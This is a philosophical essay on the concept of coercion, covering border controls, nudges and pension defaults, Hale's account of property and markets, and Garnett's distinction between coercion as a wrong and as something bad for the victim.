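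### Do closed borders coerce foreigners?

A border guard who turns a traveller back removes an option, but the traveller can go home or try another country. Whether the guard also coerces her matters because many people think that a democratic state must answer to those it coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, built an argument on this idea:

1. A democratic state must justify its coercive use of power, through a political process, to everyone over whom it uses that power.
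2. When a state controls its borders, it uses coercive power over foreigners as well as citizens.
3. So it must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as citizens, through a process in which they can take part.

He concludes that no democratic state has a right to close its borders on its own authority. Citizens and foreigners would have to control borders together, or global democratic institutions would have to hand the decision to each state.

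Abizadeh avoids the broader principle that everyone *affected* by a decision should have a say in it. He doesn't reject it, but says his argument can do without it. This makes the argument less vulnerable to the problem of unavoidable influence. A country affects foreigners when it changes its interest rates or its school timetable, but it doesn't send armed guards to enforce those decisions against them. The argument therefore needs a definition of coercion that includes borders but excludes mere influence.

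To explain why coercion needs justification, Abizadeh borrows an account of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Autonomous people have the mental capacities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion sometimes damages a person's capacities or leaves her with too few good options, but Abizadeh argues that it always violates her independence. So it matters whether a flood or a guard blocks the road, even if the traveller's options are the same. On his account, states coerce people through acts, as when officers hold someone back, and through threats of punishment.

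David Miller replied to Abizadeh in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He distinguished preventing someone from doing one thing from forcing her to do a particular thing. A robber forces his victim to hand over his money, while a state that refuses entry leaves a foreigner free to do anything else. Miller allowed an exception when prevention leaves someone without an adequate range of options. A refugee whom every safe country turns away could therefore have a complaint that a comfortable tourist does not. Kant similarly wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a country may turn a stranger away if it can do so without causing his destruction.

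Abizadeh's rejoinder to Miller, *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), describes several of Miller's examples. In one, Jane tells Peter that she will go with him to any restaurant except a certain Thai one. She removes one of his options, eating there with her, but she plainly doesn't coerce him. In another, a Scottish landowner threatens to shoot anyone who sets foot on his remote island. Most people have no wish to go there, and it seems odd to say that he coerces all of them.

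Abizadeh agrees about Jane and Peter but changes the example. Suppose Jane credibly threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he eats at the Thai restaurant. She prevents only one course of action, since he can still go to every other restaurant in town. By Miller's test she doesn't coerce him, which is very hard to believe. The example doesn't depend on the threat being so severe, because Jane would still be coercing Peter if she merely threatened to have two large men carry him out.

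The changed example suggests that Miller looked at the wrong difference. Jane controls Peter's choice in both versions and leaves him the same number of restaurants. She coerces him only in the second version, because there she threatens to use force on his body. This explanation is close to Anderson's account, and Abizadeh takes his definition of violence from Anderson.

Abizadeh also accuses Miller of repeating a mistake of Hayek's. Hayek had argued that a known, general law need not coerce anyone who can avoid breaking it. According to Abizadeh, this confuses the threat with the punishment. Someone who obeys a law to stay out of prison avoids the punishment, but the threat still controls what she does. Miller himself had made the same criticism of Hayek in 1989, using a legal prohibition as his example.

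The landowner's island is a harder case, because the people he threatens don't care about going there. Abizadeh compares them to a servant who lives well and doesn't want to leave, but whose master would beat her if she tried. Being content doesn't make her independent. If it did, a master could free his servants by persuading them to like their work. Miller might answer that the servant could easily change her mind, while most people will never care about a Scottish island. Abizadeh replies that most people are just as unlikely to want to commit murder, yet the law against murder coerces them.

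Finally, he thinks Miller's distinction would exempt far too much from democratic control. Most criminal and property law tells people what they must *not* do. If preventing people from doing things required no democratic justification, citizens would have no claim to a say in laws about theft, trespass or assault. This is a serious objection if Miller's distinction is supposed to show who gets a vote.

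Abizadeh has the stronger case on whether border controls coerce. It is less clear that everyone whom a state coerces should therefore help to make its laws. An army that drives back an invasion uses force against foreigners, but few democrats would give the invaders a say in how the country defends itself. Abizadeh could answer that the general rules of self-defence need justification to everyone, including people who might one day invade, but that an army doesn't have to hold a vote during a battle. He similarly argues that a householder doesn't need an intruder's consent to keep him out, but that the law allowing her to use force must come from a process open to those who live under it. Someone who rejects that answer could still accept that borders coerce and look for another kind of justification, such as a fair hearing for each applicant.

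### Valentini's definition and the slide to universal coercion

Laura Valentini proposed a much wider definition in *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011). On her view, a system of rules is coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on some people's freedom, compared with the freedom they would have without it. She defines coercion between individual agents similarly, and neither definition requires a threat or an intention to control anyone.

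Valentini was writing about global justice and wanted a concept that covered international trade and finance as well as states. The rules of trade may keep a farmer poor even though no official has threatened him and no single government wrote the rules. Under her definition, those rules can still count as coercive and need a justification. The definition also easily covers most border controls, since governments know that these controls keep people out and could admit more of them.

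Because the definition requires neither a threat nor an intention, it relies on its qualifying words to keep coercion from covering everything. "Foreseeably" excludes MacAskill and Mogensen's drive to the supermarket, since the driver has no idea whom she will affect or how. "Non-trivial" excludes most everyday effects, such as filling a patch of pavement where somebody else might have stood. For most people, it probably also excludes the landowner's threat, if being unable to visit one remote island makes almost no difference to them. Valentini and Abizadeh would then disagree about the island, because Abizadeh thinks that a threat of force violates people's independence even when they lose nothing they want.

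But ordinary competition often has effects that are foreseeable and serious. Suppose Ben is very hungry and is standing behind Anna when she buys the last loaf. She can see that he will go without, and she could have left it for him. If the definition covers individuals, Anna seems to coerce Ben by buying the loaf. The same would be true of someone who takes a job that a rival badly needed, or marries a person whom somebody else loves.

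Whether "avoidably" helps depends on what Anna had to be able to avoid. If she only had to be able to leave *Ben's* options alone, then almost every constraint is avoidable and the word excludes very little. If she had to be able to act without constraining anybody, then no buyer coerces anyone when Carl is waiting behind Ben and also wants the loaf, because someone will lose the chance to buy it whoever gets it. This second reading is too generous to people in power, since a dictator could point out that any set of laws constrains somebody.

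On a third, more promising reading, a constraint could count as avoidable if the person imposing it had an alternative that would have constrained people less or distributed the constraints more fairly. A robber always has such an alternative because he could leave his victim alone. Anna may not have one if she is as hungry as Ben and got to the stall first. This reading gives sensible results but requires a judgment about fairness, much like Schmidt's test for whether a driver who takes the last parking space makes others unfree. People who disagree about whether Anna should have shared the loaf will therefore disagree about whether she coerced Ben.

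Valentini's definition works better for systems of rules than for individual actions such as shopping. A legislature can't avoid having *some* law about who may use a forest, even if the law is that anyone may. But it can choose which law to have, so it makes sense to ask it to justify its choice to the people who lose by it. Hale had said much the same about statesmen and economic matters. Nobody expects Anna to justify her breakfast to Ben, and calling it coercion would not give her a reason to. If Valentini's test applied only to systems of rules, people who shop, marry and compete for jobs under those rules would not count as coercing one another just by doing so. The rules could still be coercive, and anyone they constrained could ask why the legislature had chosen them over others.

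## Nudges and the claim that influence cannot be avoided, from 2003

A cafeteria must put its food in some order, just as a legislature must have some law about who may use a forest. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the cafeteria to defend steering people towards choices that are good for them. They imagine a director who discovers that the order of the food affects what her customers take. She could arrange it to make them better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the last two.

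Their other main example is the workplace pension. In most American plans of the time, new employees had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, they belong to the plan unless they opt out. Either way, the employer sets a default, which is what happens to someone who does nothing. Defaults and the order of food are parts of choice architecture, the way options are arranged and presented. A nudge is a change in choice architecture meant to steer people without removing options or making them much more expensive or difficult to choose.

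In steps, the argument runs:

1. Someone has to decide how to arrange the food, and what happens to employees who don't choose.
2. These decisions affect what people end up with.
3. So whoever makes them cannot avoid influencing other people.
4. So it is pointless to object to such influence as such, and the useful question is which arrangement is best.

Schmidt (2017) calls this the inevitability argument in *The Power to Nudge*. It applies the weaker argument from unavoidable influence to menus and forms. Its premise is easier to defend than the claim that every act alters someone's options, because it concerns only people whose job is to design something others use.

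### From unavoidable effects to chosen aims

Thaler and Sunstein call a policy paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of influencing people's choices in a way that makes them better off. They later conclude that paternalism, "in the form of effects on individual choices, is often unavoidable". But someone can affect people's choices without having that goal. The cafeteria director might put the soup nearest the kitchen because the pot is heavy, or the most popular dish first to shorten the queue. She would still influence what people eat, but by the article's definition she wouldn't be acting paternalistically.

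One could reply that once she knows how the order affects people, she can no longer arrange the food innocently. This is partly right, because if she knows that the heavy pot pushes the fruit out of sight, it would be careless to ignore it. But then her reason to move the fruit is that it would do her customers good, and that reason does not depend on whether influence is avoidable.

Defending nudging on the grounds that influence is unavoidable requires a further premise, that if some influence of a certain kind is unavoidable, any deliberate influence of that kind is acceptable. This premise is false. A surgeon has to describe the risks of an operation somehow. She can tell her patient that 90 of every 100 people are alive five years later, or that 10 are dead, and more patients agree to the operation when they hear about the survivors. If she mentions only the survivors because she wants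 the fee, the patient has a good complaint. She can't answer it by pointing out that she had to say something, and she could also have given both figures.

Thaler and Sunstein don't rely on inevitability alone. They consider moving the desserts to another part of the cafeteria, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, and they acknowledge that this goes beyond the inevitable. Some diners would welcome the move because they can't resist a cake in front of them, but it slightly constrains everyone else who wants cake. The director doesn't have to move the desserts, so she has to defend the move by its benefits and by how little effort it takes to walk across the room.

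The inevitability argument is still a good answer to the complaint that automatic enrolment meddles with employees while the old system left them alone. Under the old system, an employee who did nothing had none of her wages put into a pension. Somebody chose that rule too, and it looks like the absence of a rule mainly because people are used to it. Hale made much the same point about property law.

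It is less clear that nobody would recommend a random order. Candidates gain some votes from being listed first on a ballot, and some American states rotate the names for that reason. Officials have to list somebody first, but voters would be outraged if officials chose the candidate they thought best for the country. We want someone to look after schoolchildren's diets, so random order is a poor way to arrange their food, but it is a good way to arrange a ballot because we don't want officials to influence how we vote.

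### Rawls on effects and aims

The political philosopher John Rawls had considered a similar problem for whole societies in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He accepted that even just institutions help some religions and ways of life gain followers while others lose them, and he thought it futile to try to cancel these effects. A state therefore can't be neutral in its effects, but he thought it could still be neutral in its aims, by not designing its institutions to favour any particular religious or philosophical doctrine.

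Suppose a state closes its offices one day a week. Any day will suit some religions better than others. If the state chooses Sunday because most businesses already close then, churches may benefit as much as if it had chosen Sunday in order to fill them, but only the second choice would break Rawls's rule.

Thaler and Sunstein use nearly the same fact as Rawls to dismiss a general objection to influence, whereas Rawls treats it as a reason to judge a state by what it is trying to do, since no state could make its effects neutral. His rule allows complaints that the inevitability argument seems to dismiss, such as that of a citizen whose government chose a holiday in order to convert her.

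The rule doesn't forbid every nudge. Money in old age is useful whatever a person believes about how to live, so a pension default need not favour any doctrine. In *Nudging for Liberals*, Moles (2015) builds on Rawls to argue that governments may use nudges to help people carry out their duties or to protect their autonomy, provided that the nudges meet the same standards of justification as any other policy. Requiring only neutral aims may also be too weak. A worker whose holy day is Tuesday could reasonably want an exemption that costs her employer almost nothing, even though nobody chose Sunday as the day off to disadvantage her.

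### Is a nudge worse than an open threat?

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the best-known philosophical objection to nudging in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They compare two employers. One gives her employees a new option by setting up a voluntary pension plan. The other designs a plan that uses what she knows about her employees' poor decision-making to get them to save more. Neither removes any option the employees already had. But Hausman and Welch think the second kind of plan can reduce employees' autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation.

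Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes the words "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice. If the message works, viewers brush their teeth without knowing that anyone has influenced them. A driver who wears her seat belt to avoid a fine, by contrast, knows what the state is doing and decides to comply. Hausman and Welch conclude that the message may threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than the seat belt law does. Only the law coerces in the narrow sense, so if they are right, showing that an influence isn't coercive doesn't show that it is harmless.

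Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when nobody can avoid it, and that the position of food in a cafeteria would sway students even if nobody had planned it. They still distinguish accidental from deliberate influence, because "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

The word "imposes" fits the secret message better than it fits an ordinary default. Suppose one employer enrols her staff automatically because she thinks they ought to save, and another does it because the payroll software came with that setting. Both let anyone leave by returning a form. It is hard to see how the first employer imposes her will on her staff if the second does not, especially if she has told them why she enrolled them.

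I think intention matters for a different reason. Someone who wants a particular result can keep adjusting the arrangement until she gets it. If too many employees opt out, an employer who wants them to save might make the form longer or harder to find. A setting that nobody chose does not change when people resist it, so they can usually learn to work around it.

### The power to nudge

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objected in 2012 to governments having the power to nudge at all. Schmidt reports that he drew on Pettit's account of domination. A government with permission to nudge has more unchecked power over its citizens, so on this view the permission reduces their liberty even before any official uses it. Grüne-Yanoff also argued that the notions of welfare used to justify nudges don't respect how much people's values differ. For example, an employee who saves nothing because she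 sends her spare money to her parents isn't making a mistake that her employer should correct.

Sunstein replies that governments can't give up choice architecture, because they have to print forms and build websites, and every form and website has some design. He adds that nudges leave people free to do something else, and that they are supposed to make people better off by their own judgment, not an official's. He also says officials should disclose what they are doing and why, including any psychological bias they mean to use. Thaler and Sunstein reject secret messages like the one about brushing teeth, even if the government announces that it will use them, because people can't monitor an influence they can't see.

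Schmidt doesn't think freedom of choice answers Grüne-Yanoff. Ben could buy bread from the friendly stallholder every day, but that didn't make him independent of her. Schmidt argues instead that citizens can control the power to nudge if the government uses it openly and they can contest it through democratic institutions. He adds that private companies already nudge their customers without such control, so public nudges may reduce the uncontrolled power people live under.

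This answers the claim that the power to nudge *must* dominate people, but it doesn't show that any actual government is under enough control. It also leaves some citizens outvoted. An outvoted employee is still better off with a default than with most laws, since she can opt out of a pension default but not out of a tax.

Sunstein's appeal to people's own judgment is harder to assess. Thaler and Sunstein admit that people's choices often depend on the starting point, so a planner can't always identify the right starting point from those choices. This difficulty is more serious the more strongly arrangements affect people.

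### How far do arrangements move choices?

The standard evidence comes from the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), who compared employees hired before and after a large American company switched its pension plan to automatic enrolment. Thaler and Sunstein report that initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent, and that another group of researchers found similar results at other companies.

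These figures are also some evidence of what employees wanted. When employees had to act to join the plan, 49 in 100 did so, and when they had to act to opt out, 14 in 100 did. If the two groups were alike and nobody acted just to defy the default, the remaining 37 in 100 would be in the plan under one rule and outside it under the other.

| Out of 100 employees | Must opt in | Must opt out |
|---|---|---|
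| 49 who act to join if they have to | In | In |
| 14 who act to leave if they have to | Out | Out |
| 37 who do nothing either way | Out | In |

The employer cannot use "what they would choose" as a guide for the 37, because their choice changes with the rule. The other 63 give her some guidance, since those who took the trouble to join outnumber those who took the trouble to leave by more than three to one. Thaler and Sunstein use this kind of comparison when they suggest choosing the rule that leads the fewest people to opt out. The comparison is better evidence than a low opt-out rate alone, because inertia may keep people in a plan they dislike.

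Some of the 37 might have joined later without the default. According to Thaler and Sunstein, most employees eventually join when their employer matches part of their contributions, and automatic enrolment mainly gets them in much sooner. Madrian and Shea also found that many automatically enrolled employees kept the default savings rate and investment fund, which few employees had picked when they had to choose. A default can therefore raise the number of savers while leading some of them to save less than they would have chosen to.

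Pension defaults may be unusually powerful. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering nudges of all kinds and more than two million participants. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across 447 measured effects from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). On the usual assumptions, an effect of that size would raise the share of people making some choice from 50 to about 67 per cent. Madrian and Shea's result is roughly one standard deviation on the same scale, more than twice the average.

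But an average of published studies can be misleading. Suppose a nudge does nothing and 100 teams test it. By the usual 5 per cent standard, chance alone will give two or three of them a statistically significant result in the hoped-for direction. If journals publish only those results, the nudge will appear to work every time. Statisticians look for signs of this selective publication, such as small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and estimate what the average would be if the missing studies were included.

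Mertens and colleagues found a moderate bias of this sort. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in a *PNAS* letter and called the bias "the real headline". After what they considered an appropriate correction, they found no remaining evidence that nudges work.

That conclusion is about nudges on average and doesn't show that every nudge fails. Any correction also depends on assumptions about studies nobody has seen. Some critics of the wider literature still expect defaults to have large effects. This may be because a default determines what an employee gets whenever she does nothing, while the order of food affects a diner only if it changes what she reaches for.

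The reanalysis matters for both sides of the moral argument. If reordering a menu hardly affects what people eat, step 2 of the inevitability argument is doubtful for menus, and the director can't claim that she had to influence her customers' diets. But critics then also have less to object to, because she has little control over anyone's deliberation.

Even a large effect would not show that a nudge coerces people. In both groups at Madrian and Shea's company, an employee could join the plan or stay out. The switch changed only which choice required a form, so it made joining slightly easier and staying out slightly harder. Strictly speaking, that constrains an employee who wants to stay out, because she has to spend a few minutes on the form. But no one threatened her, and the jump of 37 points doesn't change how long the form takes her.

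An offer can have a big effect, as when Anna's cheaper stall draws every customer in the village. A threat can coerce people even if it hardly changes their behaviour, as Abizadeh said of the law against murder.

### Resistance, openness, purpose and active choice

If influence isn't wrong as such, and a nudge can be objectionable without being coercive, we need another way to tell good nudges from bad ones. Defenders and critics have proposed asking whether people can easily resist the influence, whether they can find out about it, what its purpose is, and whether the designer could ask people to choose instead. These tests give different results when applied to four examples.

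| Influence | Easy to resist? | Open to a watchful person? | Purpose | Alternative that favours no option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit before desserts | Yes | Yes | Healthier meals | Changing the order at random |
| Automatic enrolment | Yes, by returning a form | Yes | More saving | Asking each employee to choose |
| Hidden message about brushing teeth | No | No | Healthier teeth | Sending no message |
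| Surgeon gives only the survival rate | Yes, for a patient who works out the other figure | Yes | A fee | Giving both figures |

Moles takes his account of resistance from the philosopher Yashar Saghai. On this account, a person can easily resist an influence if she can become aware of it, can hold back the response it triggers, and isn't in a situation that undermines these abilities. A customer who notices that his burger comes with salad by default can ask for chips. The account also explains what is wrong with the hidden message. But someone who can resist an influence may still not do so. An employee who never opens the letter about her pension will stay in the plan, whatever she would have thought of it.

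An influence can be easy to resist and still be unacceptable, as the surgeon's case shows. People could also easily check a pension form's false claim that there is a fee for leaving, but the claim would misrepresent an option, which Pettit counts as interference.

Grüne-Yanoff thinks openness requires people to know each time someone nudges them. Schmidt considers this too demanding, since an absent-minded person can miss even an obvious nudge. He asks only that a watchful person could detect the nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort. By comparison, few car buyers could explain the safety rules that shaped their car, yet most people don't regard those rules as secret.

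Critics have also suspected that nudges work only if people don't know about them. Schmidt cites an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) on advance directives, documents in which people say what medical care they would want if they could no longer decide. Telling people about the default didn't make it less effective. This may be because people partly take a default as advice, so knowing that someone chose it on purpose might make them more inclined to follow it. But an influence can be open and still be unacceptable, as when a robber points a gun at his victim.

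Purpose distinguishes Rawls's two Sundays, and Moles agrees that people have more to justify when they influence others intentionally. But a person's purpose is often hard to discover. An employer might set a low default contribution because she hopes her staff will at least save something, or because she wants to pay less in matching contributions. And a good purpose doesn't excuse every method, as the hidden message shows.

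The most useful question for the inevitability argument is whether an active choice could replace the default, because the answer shows how much of the influence was unavoidable. Thaler and Sunstein discuss an employer who makes every new employee tick "in" or "out". More people join than when they have to opt in, though fewer than under automatic enrolment. They reply that this is just another arrangement the employer can pick, and a somewhat paternalistic one, since many employees would rather not decide.

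Requiring people to choose also influences them, but in a different way. Hausman and Welch count it among the measures that help people to decide without pushing them towards either answer. An employer who could easily ask all her employees whether they want to enrol can't defend automatic enrolment by saying that she had to favour one option. She can still argue that it will make them better off, or that it saves them the time of filling in forms.

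She could also let them choose the nudge itself. Under a scheme that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, employees sign up in advance to save more each time they get a raise, and can leave whenever they like. Those who join have therefore asked for the influence. At the first company to try it, employees who joined raised their savings from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of their pay in a little over two years. People who volunteer for such a scheme may be unusually keen to save, so the scheme may not have caused the whole increase.

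Asking everyone isn't always possible. A cafeteria has to lay out its food in some order, and people would soon tire of a telephone that made them confirm every setting. Even the employer with two boxes on her form needs a rule for the new employee who leaves both blank, though she doesn't have to decide for anyone who ticks one.

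## Whether a concept of coercion that covers everything is useful, 1998–2026

Hale's account of property counters complaints about regulation much as the inevitability argument counters complaints about defaults. In *The Progressive Assault on Laissez Faire* (1998), the legal scholar Barbara Fried read his argument as largely tactical. Hale's opponents rejected regulation because it coerced people, and he weakened that objection by finding coercion in the arrangements they defended.

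Some later writers use Hale to condemn markets, as the conservative Sohrab Ahmari does in *Tyranny, Inc.* (2023). Others use him to argue that coercion is no special objection to regulation. They include Jedediah Britton-Purdy and colleagues on the left, in *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020), and Adrian Vermeule on the right, in *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022).

These two uses conflict. A supporter of a minimum wage might say that employers who pay less are coercing their workers, and that this is a reason to stop them. When the employers complain that the law would coerce them, the supporter might reply that there is coercion whether or not the law passes. But if coercion counts against anything that involves it, it also counts against the law, and if it doesn't count against the law because it is everywhere, it doesn't count against the employers either.

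The supporter could say that the employers' coercion is worse than the law's. That may well be true, but then the argument depends on what makes some coercion worse, which Hale's concept doesn't explain. Heath (2025), in *Hussain on the Market*, says that a critique of capitalism has to name a problem that other feasible economic systems don't share, or it is only a complaint about the human condition. Coercion in Hale's sense is not such a problem, because Hale himself thought that people under communism would face it too.

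### Refusing to give a kidney

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski criticises both Hale and the libertarians in *Are markets coercive?* (2026), an article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*. His argument against Hale began as a blog post and concerns people's rights over their own bodies. In steps, it runs:

1. On Hale's view, property is coercive because owners may exclude other people and the state will back them with force.
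2. People may also exclude others from the use of their bodies, and the state will back them with force.
3. So a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it.

Zwolinski thinks this looks like a reductio, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it has an absurd consequence.

Hale had already accepted something close to step 3. He said that workers coerce their employer by withholding their labour, which they can do only because they control their own bodies. The kidney case goes further because the workers want wages, while someone who would not give up a kidney at any price wants nothing from the patient. In this respect the refusal is more like Friday's fishing than the peanut seller's demand for five cents. But the law bars the patient from taking other people's kidneys, much as it bars Hale's hungry man from taking other people's food.

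Hale's best reply is to accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. In his neutral sense of the word, the patient faces coercion because other people stop him from taking a kidney, which would give him one more way to survive. That is true, but it doesn't follow that surgeons should take kidneys by force. The conclusion sounds absurd only to someone who hears it as an accusation against the person who refused.

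Zwolinski's second charge is harder to answer. If coercion is everywhere, he argues, the concept can't pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism. A follower of Hale could reply that a concept can apply to everything and still be useful if it comes in degrees. Every patient has a temperature, and doctors still learn something by taking it. But Hale had no way to measure coercion. He could say that a peanut seller coerces people and a mine owner coerces them more, but he had no rule for comparing harder cases.

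### Do people hear the word neutrally?

Hale's reply also requires readers to hear "coercion" without hearing a criticism. A survey of people who supported a higher minimum wage provides some evidence about this. In October 2006 the Economic Policy Institute published a statement calling for an increase, signed by 659 economists. The economists Daniel Klein and Stewart Dompe sent the signatories an open-ended questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the minimum wage violates liberty. They describe the questionnaire in *Reasons for Supporting the Minimum Wage* (2007).

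Ninety-five people took part, about 14 per cent of those who had signed. Klein discusses their answers in Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007). More than half said the law was not coercive in any significant sense, and very few simply accepted that it was.

Klein thinks they were mistaken. He defines coercion as physical aggression, or the threat of it, against someone's property, including that person's body. The state threatens employers who pay less than the minimum, so the minimum wage law is coercive by this definition. He adds that if a neighbour tried to impose a minimum wage on the rest of the street, everyone would call it coercion.

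The survey fits Hale's remark that people are reluctant to call conduct coercive when they approve of it, but it is weak evidence for it. Most of the people surveyed didn't reply, and the answers were not anonymous. Klein and Dompe also asked only supporters of the minimum wage, so we can't tell from the survey whether economists who oppose it are more willing to call it coercive. Klein is sure that they are. Even if he is right, they might oppose the law because they think it is coercive, rather than call it coercive because they oppose it.

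In *Coercion as a Political Concept*, a reply to Klein, the philosopher Liam Murphy points out that in one natural sense all the institutions that support markets are coercive, including laws against theft. Klein's opponents, he notes, could likewise say that a worker exchanges labour freely only if she has a fair range of options. A job below some minimum wage would then be coercive, and a law against such jobs would prevent coercion. Murphy concludes that "coercion" is so indeterminate that there is no right answer about the minimum wage. He thinks the real disagreement is about what rights people have, how much weight those rights carry and what governments should try to achieve.

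Murphy is probably right about the minimum wage, but a concept can be vague in some cases and clear in others. Nearly everyone who has written on the subject agrees that a robber with a gun coerces his victim. Murphy and Klein don't seem to disagree about what the state does to an employer who pays too little, so they could describe that without using the word "coercion".

Klein defends free markets, which Hale attacked, but he too wants people to be able to call a policy coercive without condemning it. He treats liberty as a rule of thumb that is right "ninety-something percent of the time", and he wants economists to admit that coercion is sometimes a good idea. He also acknowledges that the word has a strong negative connotation for everyone, which suggests that Hale's attempt to neutralise it had not succeeded after more than eighty years.

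### Grading coercion

Zwolinski agrees with Hale that we should identify coercion without making a moral judgment. He defines coercion as the restriction of people's options by other people "through the exercise of institutionally backed power". By this definition, property and markets are coercive. But he thinks the moral importance of coercion varies, and that we should ask whether a market's coercion is of a kind that ought to worry us.

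He says that competitive markets with a good safety net make coercion matter less by giving people more alternatives, protecting their vital interests and spreading power among many people. How directly one person compels another also seems relevant. A mining company that can evict a miner from his house has more direct power over him than a distant customer who stops buying coal, even if the actions of either could lead to him losing his job.

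Zwolinski gives the examples of company towns, which he thinks should worry us, and competitive labour markets, which he thinks often should not. Suppose a mining company owns the mine and every house and shop in one town, while another town has thirty employers and state support for people who are out of work. The last column of the table applies the same considerations to the kidney example.

| | Company town | Thirty employers and a safety net | The only matching donor refuses |
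|---|---|---|---|
| What the person could lose | Job, home and food | One particular job | His life |
| Alternatives | Leaving town without savings | Other jobs, or state support | Perhaps none |
| Who has the power | One company | Many employers | One person |
| How direct the compulsion is | The company can evict him | An employer stops paying him | The donor does nothing to him |

The first two columns give the results Zwolinski wants. They also explain how competition makes people less subject to coercion, which a purely rights-based account can't do. If coercion requires violating someone's rights, neither a monopolist nor a competitive firm coerces anyone by refusing a deal. Zwolinski goes too far in saying that libertarians who hold this view can't explain why competition is better, since they can say that it makes goods cheaper and better. But they can't say that it reduces coercion,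 and coercion is a large part of what worries people about company towns.

The kidney case is also a problem for Zwolinski's own account. The patient could die, he may have no alternative, and one person decides. By all three considerations Zwolinski names, the refusal looks like coercion of the most serious kind. Only directness makes it look less serious, and it isn't obvious that directness should outweigh the other three. Zwolinski could sensibly reply that serious coercion may still be justified, and that a person's claim to their own body justifies this refusal. But Hale could give the same reply, so the kidney case would no longer be a special problem for Hale.

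The definition also excludes muggers, who are clearly coercers. A mugger restricts his victim's options by threatening to stab her, but no institution backs his power, and the law forbids what he does. Zwolinski could say that he is defining only the kind of coercion that markets involve. He would then need to explain what that kind has in common with the mugger's, or it is unclear why both should be called coercion. Alternatively, he could count any use of power that rests on force, whether or not an institution supplies the force. This would include both the mugger and the property owner who has the police behind him.

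A graded account helps with Hale's claim that moving control of property only transfers constraint. Suppose a court breaks up the mining company and sells its houses to thirty landlords. The miner still needs permission to enter any of them, but he no longer loses his home if he quarrels with his employer, so the coercion matters less.

It is harder to combine the considerations when they conflict. One small town might have five employers and no unemployment benefit, while another has one employer and a generous benefit. Zwolinski's approach shows what to look for in each town, but people who disagree about the value of security and choice may still rank the towns differently.

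### Coercion as a wrong and as something bad for the victim

In *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, Garnett (2018) argues that we use the idea of coercion for two purposes. Sometimes we want to know whether someone has acted wrongly, or whether a contract is binding. At other times we want to know whether a person's life is going worse because somebody else is controlling it. He thinks these questions require different concepts, and that philosophers have confused the two because a robber coerces his victim in both senses.

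Two pharmacists illustrate coercion as a wrong. Both ask $50 for medicine that a patient urgently needs. The first runs a private business, and $50 is a reasonable price. The second works for the state and is supposed to hand out the medicine for free, so the $50 is a bribe. The patient faces the same choice in both cases, but only the second pharmacist wrongs him, and he could fairly demand his money back only from her. Garnett concludes that coercion in this sense depends on people's rights, as Wertheimer and others had said.

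Coercion in the other sense consists in being subject to someone else's will. Garnett's conditions for the case in which one person arranges another's options are roughly these:

1. The victim acts because she believes that this is her only way to avoid something sufficiently bad.
2. The coercer has got her to act by making this true, or by making her falsely believe it.
3. The coercer isn't moved only by the same reasons as the victim.

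The last condition excludes someone who gives a painkiller to a friend in terrible pain. The friend has no other relief, but they both want her to take the pill for the same reason. If the giver also wants to test a new drug on her, and she doesn't share that aim, she is subject to his will with respect to the test.

This kind of coercion need not involve losing any options. Suppose a highwayman demands a traveller's money, and neither of them knows that he would drop dead of a heart attack if she refused. She could have kept both her money and her life, but she hands over the money in fear, and he has coerced her. Garnett also points out that a traveller who defies a highwayman has the same options as one who gives in, but only the one who gives in has acted under coercion. So even a perfect count of lost options would not measure how much coercion there is.

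Therefore Garnett's concept doesn't cover everything. A person who refuses to donate a kidney doesn't coerce the patient, because he isn't getting the patient to do anything. Nor does Anna coerce Ben by buying the last loaf. But a man who offers a starving person $1,000 for a kidney does coerce him, because the buyer has made selling it the only way to avoid starvation. Garnett says a million-dollar offer would also be coercive, though much less exploitative.

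The million-dollar case is hard to accept at first, since the seller might be delighted. Garnett claims that being subject to another person's will is one bad effect of the sale, but that the money may easily outweigh it and leave the seller better off overall.

More awkwardly, Garnett's conditions imply that the honest pharmacist coerces her patient if hers is the only pharmacy, even though he can easily afford the $50. He pays because he has no other way to get well, she makes this true by refusing to give the medicine away, and she wants the money while he wants his health. Garnett could say that the harm is slight, but it is strange to find any harm of this kind in an ordinary purchase. Still, the coercion disappears if a second pharmacy opens, so Garnett's concept, unlike Hale's, separates monopolies over necessities from other trade.

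Garnett applies the distinction to a propertyless worker who accepts a dangerous, badly paid job because he would otherwise starve. The employer may not be wronging him, since she may have no duty to offer better terms and might go bankrupt if she did. But the worker is still subject to her will. Defenders of capitalism can therefore be right that he hasn't suffered coercion as a wrong, while socialists are right that he has suffered it as something bad. To show that capitalism is unjustified, a critic would also have to weigh its other harms and benefits and show that another system would do better overall.

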